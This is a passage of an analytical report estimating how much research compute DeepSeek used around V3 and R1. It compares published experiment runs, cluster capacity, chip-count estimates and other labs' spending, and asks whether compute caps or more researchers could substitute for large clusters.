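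### Adding up the published runs

Barnett's catalogue covers 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including methods inherited from earlier versions of those models. For each innovation, it lists the total training compute used in the original paper, and some of these figures came directly from the researchers.

The catalogue's entries total 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of V3's pre-training compute. The catalogue lists 17 innovations for V3. DeepSeek developed five of them, which account for more than a third of the catalogue's total compute.

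| DeepSeek's entries in the catalogue | Compute (FLOP) | Share of V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained mixture-of-experts | 1.19 × 10²³ | 3.6% |
| Multi-head latent attention | 1.56 × 10²³ | 4.7% |
| Load balancing with biases | 0.03 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Multi-token prediction | 1.74 × 10²³ | 5.3% |
| Fill-in-the-middle training | 0.86 × 10²³ | 2.6% |
| Total | 5.4 × 10²³ | 16% |

At V3's efficiency, these runs would take about 436,000 H800 GPU-hours and cost $870,000, which is a lot for a research paper, though little for a company. Among the catalogue's innovations, excluding those that needed almost no compute, the median used 2.76 × 10²¹ FLOP. Four of DeepSeek's five used more than 30 times as much, partly because they are more recent. Barnett finds that the compute behind such papers has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

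Multi-token prediction, the largest of the five, uses an extra module to predict the token after the next one. The module combines the main model's vector for the current position with the vector for the next token, then passes the result through one more layer. Training adds the module's loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the main loss.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* suggests that this might help because each position in the text provides more training signal and because the model may learn to plan ahead. After training, a service can run the model without the module, or use the module's guesses to generate text faster.

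DeepSeek tested the method on two pairs of models, adding the module to one model in each pair. The smaller models had 2.4 billion active parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The larger ones had 20.9 billion and trained on 540 billion, and they took 78 percent of the compute. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 20.7 to 26.8 in the small pair and from 44.5 to 53.7 in the large one. But the models' error in predicting ordinary text barely changed, and the larger model's MMLU score fell from 67.5 to 66.6.

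DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction builds on earlier work at Meta. Meta's experiments took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, the largest entry in the catalogue and more than twice as much compute as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek used the results without having to run those experiments itself.

The fill-in-the-middle entry does not belong with the test runs. This method moves a passage from the middle of a document to the end, so that the model learns to complete code from the text before and after the gap. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes applying it to half the documents when training a 16-billion-parameter coding model on 6 trillion additional tokens. The model has 2.4 billion active parameters, so that training took 8.64 × 10²² FLOP, the same figure as in the catalogue.

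DeepSeek released that model, so the compute went into a product. The paper has no matching model trained without the method. The only other model in the series is much larger and used ordinary next-token prediction, so comparing the two would not isolate the method's effect. In the paper's actual experiments, Zhu and colleagues tested data by training 1-billion-parameter models on an old and a new collection of code, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

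The catalogue also leaves out much of DeepSeek's published work on the four main innovations. It omits the larger load-balancing tests, the FP8 tests and, because it covers only pre-training, GRPO. The next table adds these runs and gives a range where it is unclear what to count.

| Innovation | Barnett (10²³ FLOP) | Recount (10²³ FLOP) | Main reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts, with load balancing | 1.2 | 2.8–3.1 | One 16-billion-parameter run produced a released model |
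| Multi-head latent attention | 1.6 | 1.6–3.0 | Barnett may have left out the dense models |
| FP8 training | – | 1.8–2.7 | The BF16 models may also have served in other tests |
| GRPO | – | 0.01–0.04 | The number of runs beyond the main one is uncertain |
| Four innovations | 2.8 | 6.1–8.8 | |
| Multi-token prediction | 1.7 | 1.7 | |
| Fill-in-the-middle training | 0.9 | 0–0.9 | The run produced a released model |
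| All six | 5.4 | 7.8–11.4 | |

The totals use unrounded figures. The lower FP8 figure assumes that both BF16 models were also used in other tests. The larger BF16 model could be a continuation of a large model from either the load-balancing tests, which stopped at 578 billion tokens, or the multi-token tests, which stopped at 540 billion.

The published runs for the four innovations therefore took 19 to 27 percent as much compute as V3's pre-training. At V3's efficiency, they would need 500,000 to 700,000 H800 GPU-hours and cost $1.0 million to $1.4 million.

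DeepSeek certainly used more compute than this on the four innovations, because papers leave out most failed and preparatory runs. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, reports that multi-head latent attention took a whole team several months. If such a team had 256 H800s for three months, it would have had about 550,000 GPU-hours, or 2 to 4.5 times what the published attention tests would need. The chip count is hypothetical, but the example shows how easily development can use more compute than the final comparison.

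On the other hand, the discoveries may have required less compute than the published total. More than half of the recounted compute went into models with over 100 billion parameters, where DeepSeek mainly confirmed results it had already seen in smaller ones. A lab with less compute could have skipped some of those runs and accepted a greater risk that a method would fail in the final model. It could also have stopped unpromising runs sooner, as Barnett expects researchers to do when compute is scarce.

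### What DeepSeek's chips could do in a year

The cluster that trained V3 had 2,048 H800s. Running all year, it would provide

2,048 × 8,760 hours = 17.9 million GPU-hours

V3's reported training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 57 days of the cluster's time, about 16 percent of a year. All the published runs for the four innovations would have taken another 10 to 15 days at V3's efficiency. R1 and R1-Zero together needed the equivalent of three days.

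DeepSeek also trained other models in 2024. By the counting rule, V2 took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the two DeepSeek-Coder-V2 models together took 0.8 × 10²⁴. At V3's efficiency, that adds 1.5 million GPU-hours, though the true figure is probably higher because V3 was the first of these models to benefit from FP8 at full scale. Subtracting all these final runs, including V3's, from one year on the H800 cluster leaves about 13.5 million GPU-hours, nearly five times what V3 used.

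DeepSeek also had access to an older and larger cluster. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI in its trading. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the export rules. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes how DeepSeek's engineers built a cluster from these chips for about half the price of Nvidia's standard system.

Ten thousand chips provide 87.6 million GPU-hours a year, but an A100 does much less work per hour than an H800. One of the paper's benchmarks makes it possible to estimate the difference. When the engineers trained the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE model on 320 A100s, each training step took 10.71 seconds and processed 4,608 sequences of 4,096 tokens. With 2.8 billion active parameters, the average speed of each chip was

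6 × 2.8 billion × 4,608 × 4,096 ÷ (10.71 × 320) ≈ 93 trillion operations per second

That is 27 percent of the average H800's speed during V3's pre-training. By this measure, the A100 cluster could do the work of 23.6 million H800 GPU-hours a year, more than the newer cluster could. Together, the two could provide almost 42 million a year, of which V3's final run would take about 7 percent.

The A100 cluster was better suited to test runs than to training a model as large as V3. The eight chips in each server share a single network connection, which slows large mixture-of-experts runs. On the DeepSeekMoE benchmark, doubling the number of chips from 320 to 640 made training only 1.6 times as fast. But with 320 chips per run, the cluster could train 31 such models at once. Each would need about 13 days to process the 2 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used, so the cluster could complete more than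 800 runs a year.

The software also suits research because it can pause a task, save the model and resume later, which lets many researchers share the cluster. An and colleagues report 99 percent utilization, which apparently means that almost every chip has a task, not that the chips run near their peak speed. They argue that AI developers need a cluster with at least tens of thousands of GPUs because researchers often need to train several models at once.

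These figures are upper limits for DeepSeek's research on the two clusters. Some chip time went to High-Flyer's own work, some to answering customers' questions, and some was surely lost to repairs and idle periods. DeepSeek has not published how it divided the time.

The upper limit would be much higher if DeepSeek had more chips than its papers describe. Estimates from January 2025 differ widely. Patel and colleagues put its holdings at about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. *DeepSeek*, from the German technology site heise, breaks down SemiAnalysis's count and includes the A100s as well. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* summarizes a meeting of Chinese researchers and investors who thought the true number was far lower.

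| Chip | DeepSeek's papers | Geopolitechs | SemiAnalysis, per heise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | About 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 2,048 | Possibly 3,000 | 10,000 |
| H100 | – | – | 10,000 |
| H20 | – | – | 30,000 |

Half of the chips in SemiAnalysis's count are H20s, which Nvidia made for China after the export rules tightened. According to heise, the H20 has much less computing power than the H100 but plenty of fast memory, so it is more useful for serving customers than for training. Patel and colleagues also say DeepSeek had many H20s on order, so some may not yet have arrived. For research on V3, the important question is whether DeepSeek had 20,000 H100s and H800s or only 2,000 to 3,000 H800s.

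Neither answer is based on published records. Patel and colleagues present their count as a belief, and heise says the H100s came through the gray market, where records would be hard to find. The participants in Geopolitechs' summary were anonymous, relied on public information, and assumed that DeepSeek had bought no banned chips. Interconnects cites estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 A100 equivalents, which is less computing power than 50,000 H100s.

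Later evidence favors the lower estimates. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said in July 2026 that the company had the equivalent of only 20,000 H100s and that most had arrived in the past month or two, according to Naslovi.net's *DeepSeek* (2026). If so, it had fewer than 10,000 H100 equivalents before those chips arrived. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 20,000 chips a year and a half earlier, counting H100s and H800s alone. Both accounts could be true only if Liang left out many chips, such as High-Flyer's.

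Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them costs another $944 million. Companies use servers for years, and High-Flyer and DeepSeek used these for trading, serving customers, research and training many models. If the server and operating costs both cover four years, they come to about $640 million a year for all those uses. The $1.6 billion is therefore not comparable to V3's $5.6 million, though news reports often compare them.

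Even that looks high for DeepSeek alone. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that the company spent about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025 (*消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元*, 2026). That sum does not include the continuing value of chips bought earlier, but DeepSeek was far better known and had many more users in 2025 than in 2024.

### How other companies divide their spending

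Few AI companies reveal how much compute they use for research. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (the company behind GLM-5), had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those figures with the cost of the models the companies had released. The article, published by Epoch AI, also includes the group's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

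To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu divided each model's training compute by a plausible chip speed, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. They matched each spending period with models released about three months later, because companies pay for the research before a model comes out. The last column below is V3's $5.576 million divided by each company's share.

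| Company | Research compute spending in about a year | Share for final runs | Implied total for V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $58 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $45 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $25 million |

The implied totals include the final run, so the research alone would cost $19 million to $52 million. The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, with a likely range of 6 to 24 percent. Z.ai's research spending figure covers only outside computing services, and including its own hardware would lower the share for final runs.

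A more basic problem with applying these shares to V3 is that they compare a company's research over a year with all the models it released, and V3 was only one of DeepSeek's. Adding V2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 raises the cost of the final runs to about $8.6 million at V3's efficiency. The same shares would then imply total compute spending of $38 million to $90 million for the year.

That larger total would not all belong to V3 either. DeepSeek published its mixture-of-experts design in January 2024, so some of the research behind V3 took place before that year. Some of the research in 2024 was for R1 and later models. V2, V3 and R1 all use multi-head latent attention, and there is no correct way to divide its research compute among them.

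The method also gives a lower estimate of total spending when a company makes its final run more efficient. FP8 probably saved $0.9 million to $1.5 million in V3's pre-training. If DeepSeek had never developed it, V3's final run would have cost that much more, and the shares would imply $4 million to $16 million more in total spending, even though DeepSeek would have done less research. Final runs should make up an unusually small share of spending at a company that works hard to make them cheap.

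A company that follows others, by contrast, should have a higher share, because it can skip experiments the leaders have already done. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax's figure fits this idea but Z.ai's does not. DeepSeek borrowed most of the methods in V3 but also developed several of its own, so neither MiniMax nor OpenAI is an obvious model for its spending.

The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Research may account for a smaller share of operations, because experiments often leave chips idle between runs or fail partway through. This matters less for an estimate in GPU-hours, which include the wasted time.

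Final training can take a much smaller share of a single project's compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examines all the compute used to develop Moshi, a speech model, apart from the language model it was built on. Design and tuning took 71 percent, while training the final models took less than 4 percent. If final training took the same share for V3, the total would be above $139 million, or 70 million H800 GPU-hours. DeepSeek's two documented clusters could not have provided that much in a year. Moshi's share was probably low because its final runs were small relative to the number of designs its developers tried. The number of experiments a team needs does not rise in proportion to the size of its final model.

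### The likely size of the research budget

The main unknown for the four innovations is how much unpublished work they took. If, as seems reasonable, failed runs, tuning and early versions used one to five times as much compute as the published tests, the total including those tests would be 1 to 4.3 million H800 GPU-hours, or $2 million to $9 million.

The lower end is plausible because DeepSeek did most of its searching with small models. The 14 smallest runs in the DeepSeekMoE paper averaged 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP each. A thousand failed runs of that size would need only about 200,000 GPU-hours at V3's efficiency and cost $400,000. Thirty-two unpublished runs as large as DeepSeek's usual 16-billion-parameter tests would double the lowest estimate for the published work.

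Reaching the upper end would take about 230 unpublished runs of that larger size, or fewer if some failed runs used models with over 200 billion parameters. That seems high for a team that says it did little tuning at large scale, but not impossible over a year or more. Inefficient chip use would also raise the total, especially for GRPO. The R1 experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model may alone have cost $170,000.

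The estimate for the whole research program covers about a year of work leading to V3 and R1. It includes experiments with data, training settings and model designs that DeepSeek abandoned, but not the final runs. A range of 6 to 25 million H800 GPU-hours fits most of the evidence. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $12 million to $50 million, or two to nine times the reported cost of V3.

The lower end of the estimate is slightly above Interconnects' lowest guess of 5.6 million GPU-hours, which covers only pre-training experiments. The upper end assumes that DeepSeek used all the time left on its H800 cluster after the final runs and half the capacity of the A100 cluster. Adding V3's training gives a total of $18 million to $56 million, close to the $25 million to $58 million that the other companies' shares imply. This agreement gives the estimate some support, but those shares are too rough to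 confirm it.

| Compute | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Compared with V3's reported training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four innovations, published runs | 0.5–0.7 million | $1.0–1.4 million | 0.2–0.3 times |
| Four innovations, all runs | 1–4.3 million | $2–9 million | 0.4–1.5 times |
| Whole research program | 6–25 million | $12–50 million | 2–9 times |

The four innovations would thus account for about a sixth of the research budget if both estimates are at the low end or both at the high end. Much of the rest would have gone to preparing data and choosing training settings, which every developer has to do even if it invents no new methods.

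The estimate for the whole program depends most on the number of chips available for research. Every additional tenth of the A100 cluster's time adds 2.4 million H800 GPU-hours, or nearly $5 million. If SemiAnalysis is right and DeepSeek had 20,000 H100s and H800s for research and other work, half their time would come to 88 million GPU-hours a year, worth $175 million. If research used that half, V3's final run would be about 3 percent of the combined total.

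## Whether such ideas can be found and tested on small clusters

DeepSeek's published test runs for the four innovations would take 10 to 15 days on its 2,048 H800s, or about two years on 32 of them. How much of this work a smaller laboratory could skip depends on what the compute was for. Researchers need some compute to conceive an idea, which includes seeing the first signs that it works. They usually need more to confirm that it holds at scale, and may need still more to benefit from it in their own model.

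### From first signs to a finished model

| Innovation | Conceiving it | Confirming it at scale | Profiting from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained mixture-of-experts | Runs of about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Runs of 2 to 7 × 10²² FLOP | Many well-connected chips; the gain grows with scale |
| Multi-head latent attention | Calculation, then runs of about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.6 to 3 × 10²³ FLOP in all | Many users or long texts |
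| FP8 training | Arithmetic tests on one chip | Runs of 2 × 10²² to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Chips with 8-bit arithmetic; the saving is a share of the training cost |
| GRPO | Less than 10²¹ FLOP | 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero | A strong base model, which others can download |

In all four cases, getting the first signs of promise took little compute. A typical small run in the DeepSeekMoE paper would take about a day on eight H100s if they ran as fast as V3's chips did. Researchers could calculate MLA's memory saving from the sizes of its vectors, without training a model.

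Confirming these ideas took far more compute, though not always for the same reason. Mixture-of-experts and MLA had to keep their advantage in bigger models, while FP8 had to stay stable through long runs. GRPO needed a more capable model to start from. DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME competition with its general 7- and 16-billion-parameter models, so a lab limited to those sizes might have given up on long reasoning.

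GRPO is still the easiest of the four ideas for a small laboratory to benefit from, because DeepSeek publishes its base models. Mixture-of-experts is the hardest, because a cluster must hold all the experts in memory even though each token uses only a few. The savings from FP8 depend on the training budget, and would be only a few hundred dollars on a $3,000 run.

### What a limit on compute would have prevented

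Barnett estimated how many of the 36 catalogued innovations researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute, based on the compute needed for the experiments in each original paper. A cap at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

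A cap of 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-2's training, leaves 18 of the 36 innovations, and these look little like DeepSeek's work. Nine of them used negligible total compute, and the rest include early steps such as the original transformer of 2017, the basic design of today's language models. None of the eight innovations from 2024 is among the 18.

The hardware result is even less informative about DeepSeek, because the catalogue gives no hardware figure for 13 innovations, including all five of DeepSeek's. At the speed V3's chips achieved, eight H100s could do about 8.7 × 10²² FLOP a year. They could finish the 14 smallest DeepSeekMoE runs in two weeks, but the published runs for all four innovations would take them 7 to 10 years. DeepSeek's 145-billion-parameter model would not have fit in their memory during training. A 32-bit copy of its weights alone takes up 580 of the 640 gigabytes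 on eight standard H100s.

Barnett notes that the test overstates the effect of a cap, because researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments or let their chips run longer. But two other weaknesses make caps look less harmful than they would be. The test treats each innovation separately, although a cap on everyone would also have reduced the outside work that DeepSeek borrowed. And original papers often leave out later validation at scale, as the first paper on DeepSeek's load-balancing method did.

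The experiments are also growing. Compute per paper rose 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that used almost none. The speed of the hardware rose 2.1-fold a year, but computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That compute would cost $1.6 million at V3's efficiency.

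Part of this growth may reflect the compute researchers had rather than what they needed. Groups with more hardware also tended to use more operations in their papers.

### Gains that depend on scale

An innovation might also take little compute to test but help only in large models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sort innovations by whether their benefit depends on the amount of compute used. A compute-independent innovation gives a similar improvement with little compute and with much. A compute-dependent one helps small models little, or even makes them worse, but helps large models a great deal.

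The improvement is measured as a compute-equivalent gain, so a gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute as the old one to reach the same performance.

The experiments used nanoGPT, a small open-source implementation of GPT-2, in two sizes. The researchers trained each version for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps it took to match the baseline's final loss. If a version never reached that loss, they compared how long it and the baseline took to reach the version's best loss.

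| Change to the baseline | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range. FlashAttention calculates ordinary attention in an order that moves less data, which cut the larger model's training from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of operations. Sanderson and colleagues class the first three changes as compute-independent. They argue from the combined gain of 3.5 that models could keep improving even without more compute. They class multi-query and sparse attention as compute-dependent because both harmed the small model but barely harmed the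 larger one.

Two model sizes this close together are weak evidence for either class. The combined gain fell by nearly half when the model doubled in size, although "independent" suggests that it shouldn't depend on size. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.535 and 3.418, compared with 3.542), which should give gains above 1 under the paper's definition.

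The experiments did not include mixture-of-experts. Sanderson and colleagues class it as compute-dependent because they expect its largest gains in models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and because it needs the memory and fast connections of a big cluster. They estimate that it improves efficiency by a factor of 7 to 11. The higher figure comes from comparing the GPU-hours of V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, so it also reflects every other difference between those models.

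Josephson (2025), who co-wrote the study, goes further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, attributing V3's efficiency to MLA, mixture-of-experts and mixed-precision training and writing that DeepSeek's most impactful innovations were compute-dependent. The study itself does not classify MLA or FP8, but it classifies multi-query attention, a related method, as compute-dependent on the grounds that a smaller cache matters more as models and texts grow. It leaves out GRPO along with all other reinforcement learning.

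### Whether DeepSeek's tests contradict the classification

DeepSeek validated its main pre-training methods in runs of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, far below V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴. This is consistent with the definition of a compute-dependent innovation in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, which concerns the scale at which an innovation helps most. The paper allows that researchers may first find such an innovation in small experiments.

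Josephson claims that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, had objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal a compute-dependent gain.

A laboratory would not need a frontier-scale cluster for validation runs like DeepSeek's, but it would need far more than eight chips. On 256 H800s, a run with one of DeepSeek's usual 16-billion-parameter models would take two and a half days, and one of the larger FP8 runs would take about 15 days. These runs each used between 0.6 and 3.4 percent of V3's pre-training compute.

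The benefit of mixture-of-experts was clear even in DeepSeek's 2-billion-parameter tests. The design is compute-dependent only in that the gain grows with training compute, as Tian and colleagues found.

The other three innovations fit the two classes less neatly. MLA's memory saving can be calculated, so only its effect on quality needs checking in larger models. FP8 speeds up small models as well as large ones, but its errors may not noticeably harm a model until it has trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. GRPO comes closest to meeting the strict definition of compute dependence, because its benefit for long reasoning barely appeared in the smaller models.

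### The record of older innovations

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined whether the gains from earlier advances depended on scale. They started from an estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The individual changes they tested in small transformers, such as newer activation functions and optimizers, explained less than a tenfold gain.

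They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes tokens one after another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. Two changes account for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale, where multipliers add up. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7.

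If this is right, developers with large budgets have gained much more from new algorithms than those with small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues add that a transformative idea may show only a modest benefit in a small test, so limits on compute would make such ideas harder to discover as well as less useful.

Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation to more than 100,000 times that compute. Epoch AI also suggests that better training data may explain much of the progress usually credited to algorithms. The study stops at 2023, before MLA and GRPO, and treats mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold efficiency gain, a figure taken from earlier research. Treating the gain as constant conflicts with the classification by Sanderson's group and with Tian and colleagues' measurements.

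The experiments also give some reason for optimism about small clusters. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters, but testing a series of sizes was enough to show their growing advantage over LSTMs, a trend that a comparison at a single small size would have missed.

### How far small runs can predict large ones

Reading such trends correctly takes more care than researchers usually give small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. They tried different combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. They found no reliable pattern with 4 or 16 combinations, but their predictions became accurate with 256.

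Small models need this search because they are unusually sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. The search takes little compute, since the smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU. It would have helped the field decide where in a transformer to place the normalization layers, a question that took years to settle. Lourie and colleagues reached the accepted answer with small models alone. They caution that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate exact losses.

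*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) stresses that small runs, however well tuned, cannot establish that their results carry over to large ones, so somebody has to train larger models to check. The paper cites one success, in which developers predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But predicting the loss of one design is easier than choosing between two designs that differ by a fraction of a percent, as DeepSeek's load-balancing methods did.

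Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Rewards for individual reasoning steps, for example, helped in *DeepSeekMath* but not in DeepSeek's work on R1. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design has held up much better at large scale. No run in the original paper used more than 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek kept the design with minor changes in V4-Pro, which used nearly 300 times that amount.

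### Replacing compute with researchers

A laboratory with few chips might compensate with more or better researchers, who would choose experiments more carefully. Economists describe how well this works with the elasticity of substitution (σ). Researchers can make up for missing compute fairly easily if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, compute becomes a bottleneck and adding researchers helps less and less. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for AI research to learn whether AI systems that do research could accelerate progress without more chips. The estimate also matters for a laboratory that has few chips.

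Their model combines research compute K and researchers L into one measure of research effort:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant γ sets the weight of compute. The table uses equal weights to illustrate what σ implies for a laboratory that loses 90 percent of its compute.

| Elasticity σ | Researchers needed to keep research effort constant |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.5 times as many |
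| 0.83 | 81 times as many |
| 0 | No number is enough |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations. When they measured research compute in operations, σ was 2.58, which makes researchers a good substitute for compute.

They then measured research compute in near-frontier experiments, dividing each company's total by the compute of its training runs. Operations had become cheaper, but frontier models had grown so fast that each experiment had become more expensive. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

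If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the final one, they can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. But as long as that fraction stays fixed, the experiments still grow with the frontier, so testing at small scale does not by itself change the estimate of σ.

The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. This puts training compute on both sides of the equation in the second version, which partly predetermines the result. Epoch AI later estimated a very different ratio for OpenAI, with final runs at less than a tenth of research compute spending. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio was constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over time.

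Later work has not settled the question. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the estimates inconclusive. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, or at least asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each. Ho and Whitfill also argue, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that the existing data are too unreliable.

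A σ slightly below 1 might still allow much faster progress without more compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, equivalent to a σ of 0.83. At that value, with compute fixed, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up progress about 30-fold before reaching the ceiling. But a laboratory can't add unlimited talent, and the table shows how many more people it would need to offset a large loss of compute.

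### If experiments must grow with the frontier

The two estimates of σ differ because they are based on different assumptions about the size of a useful experiment. The same assumption determines how long a fixed cluster remains useful for research. One of DeepSeek's larger load-balancing runs took about 2 percent of V3's pre-training compute. At V3's efficiency, all 2,048 H800s could finish such a run in 29 hours, or about 300 a year.

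The table shows how many runs the same cluster could complete later if they stayed the same size, grew 2.5-fold a year like the experiments in Barnett's catalogue, or grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for the training compute of notable models.

| Time | Same size | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Growing 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| After two years | 300 | 48 | 18 |
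| After four years | 300 | 7 | 1 |

A modest cluster can keep producing ideas indefinitely if useful experiments stay the same size. If experiments must remain a fixed share of the largest runs, the cluster is nearly useless for confirming ideas after four years, however good its researchers are. Published experiments fall between these cases, having grown quickly but more slowly than frontier models. This suggests that researchers can learn from tests that are increasingly small relative to those models, although the papers may omit some of the supporting validation.

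A lasting shortage of compute may also change the kind of idea researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past innovations may favor large models because developers expected to keep scaling up. Laboratories that remain short of compute might instead find algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do. DeepSeek similarly designed V3 around the H800's slow links, but it still had two thousand chips on which to test the design.

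## How DeepSeek has fared against laboratories with more compute

DeepSeek's releases since 2024 provide a rough test of whether good ideas can fully replace a frontier-scale cluster. If they can, its models should keep up with those of companies that have many times more chips. The test is imperfect because the leading companies rarely disclose how much compute their models took, and because DeepSeek has learned a great deal from them.

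### V3, Llama and the falling cost of training

DeepSeek fares best in comparison with Meta. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100 chips, while training V3 took 2.8 million on H800s, which do about as much arithmetic per hour. V3 still beat Llama on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report.

Nearly all of this elevenfold saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama is a dense model that uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, eleven times as many as V3. The chips ran at similar average speeds in both projects, so FP8 and DeepSeek's communication schedule did little more than offset the extra network traffic of a mixture-of-experts model. Google researchers had published mixture-of-experts models years earlier, and Meta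 chose not to use one.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay that V3's low cost should have surprised nobody. By his calculation, quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, the cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should by then have been three to four times cheaper. He judged V3 to be worse than those models, by enough to account for another factor of two in cost. Together, these factors would make a cost eight times lower "totally normal".

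In a passage of his essay quoted by BGR, Amodei describes V3 as close in performance to American models seven to ten months older and a good deal cheaper, though "not anywhere near the ratios people have suggested". PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he also said DeepSeek's total spending as a company was not very different from that of American AI laboratories.

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about five times as much to train as DeepSeek reported for V3, the saving was no greater than the general decline in training costs would predict. But training costs decline only because laboratories keep finding better methods, and a company keeps up only by inventing or copying them. V3's cost therefore shows that DeepSeek kept pace with the field on a small cluster, but not how much of the progress was its own work.

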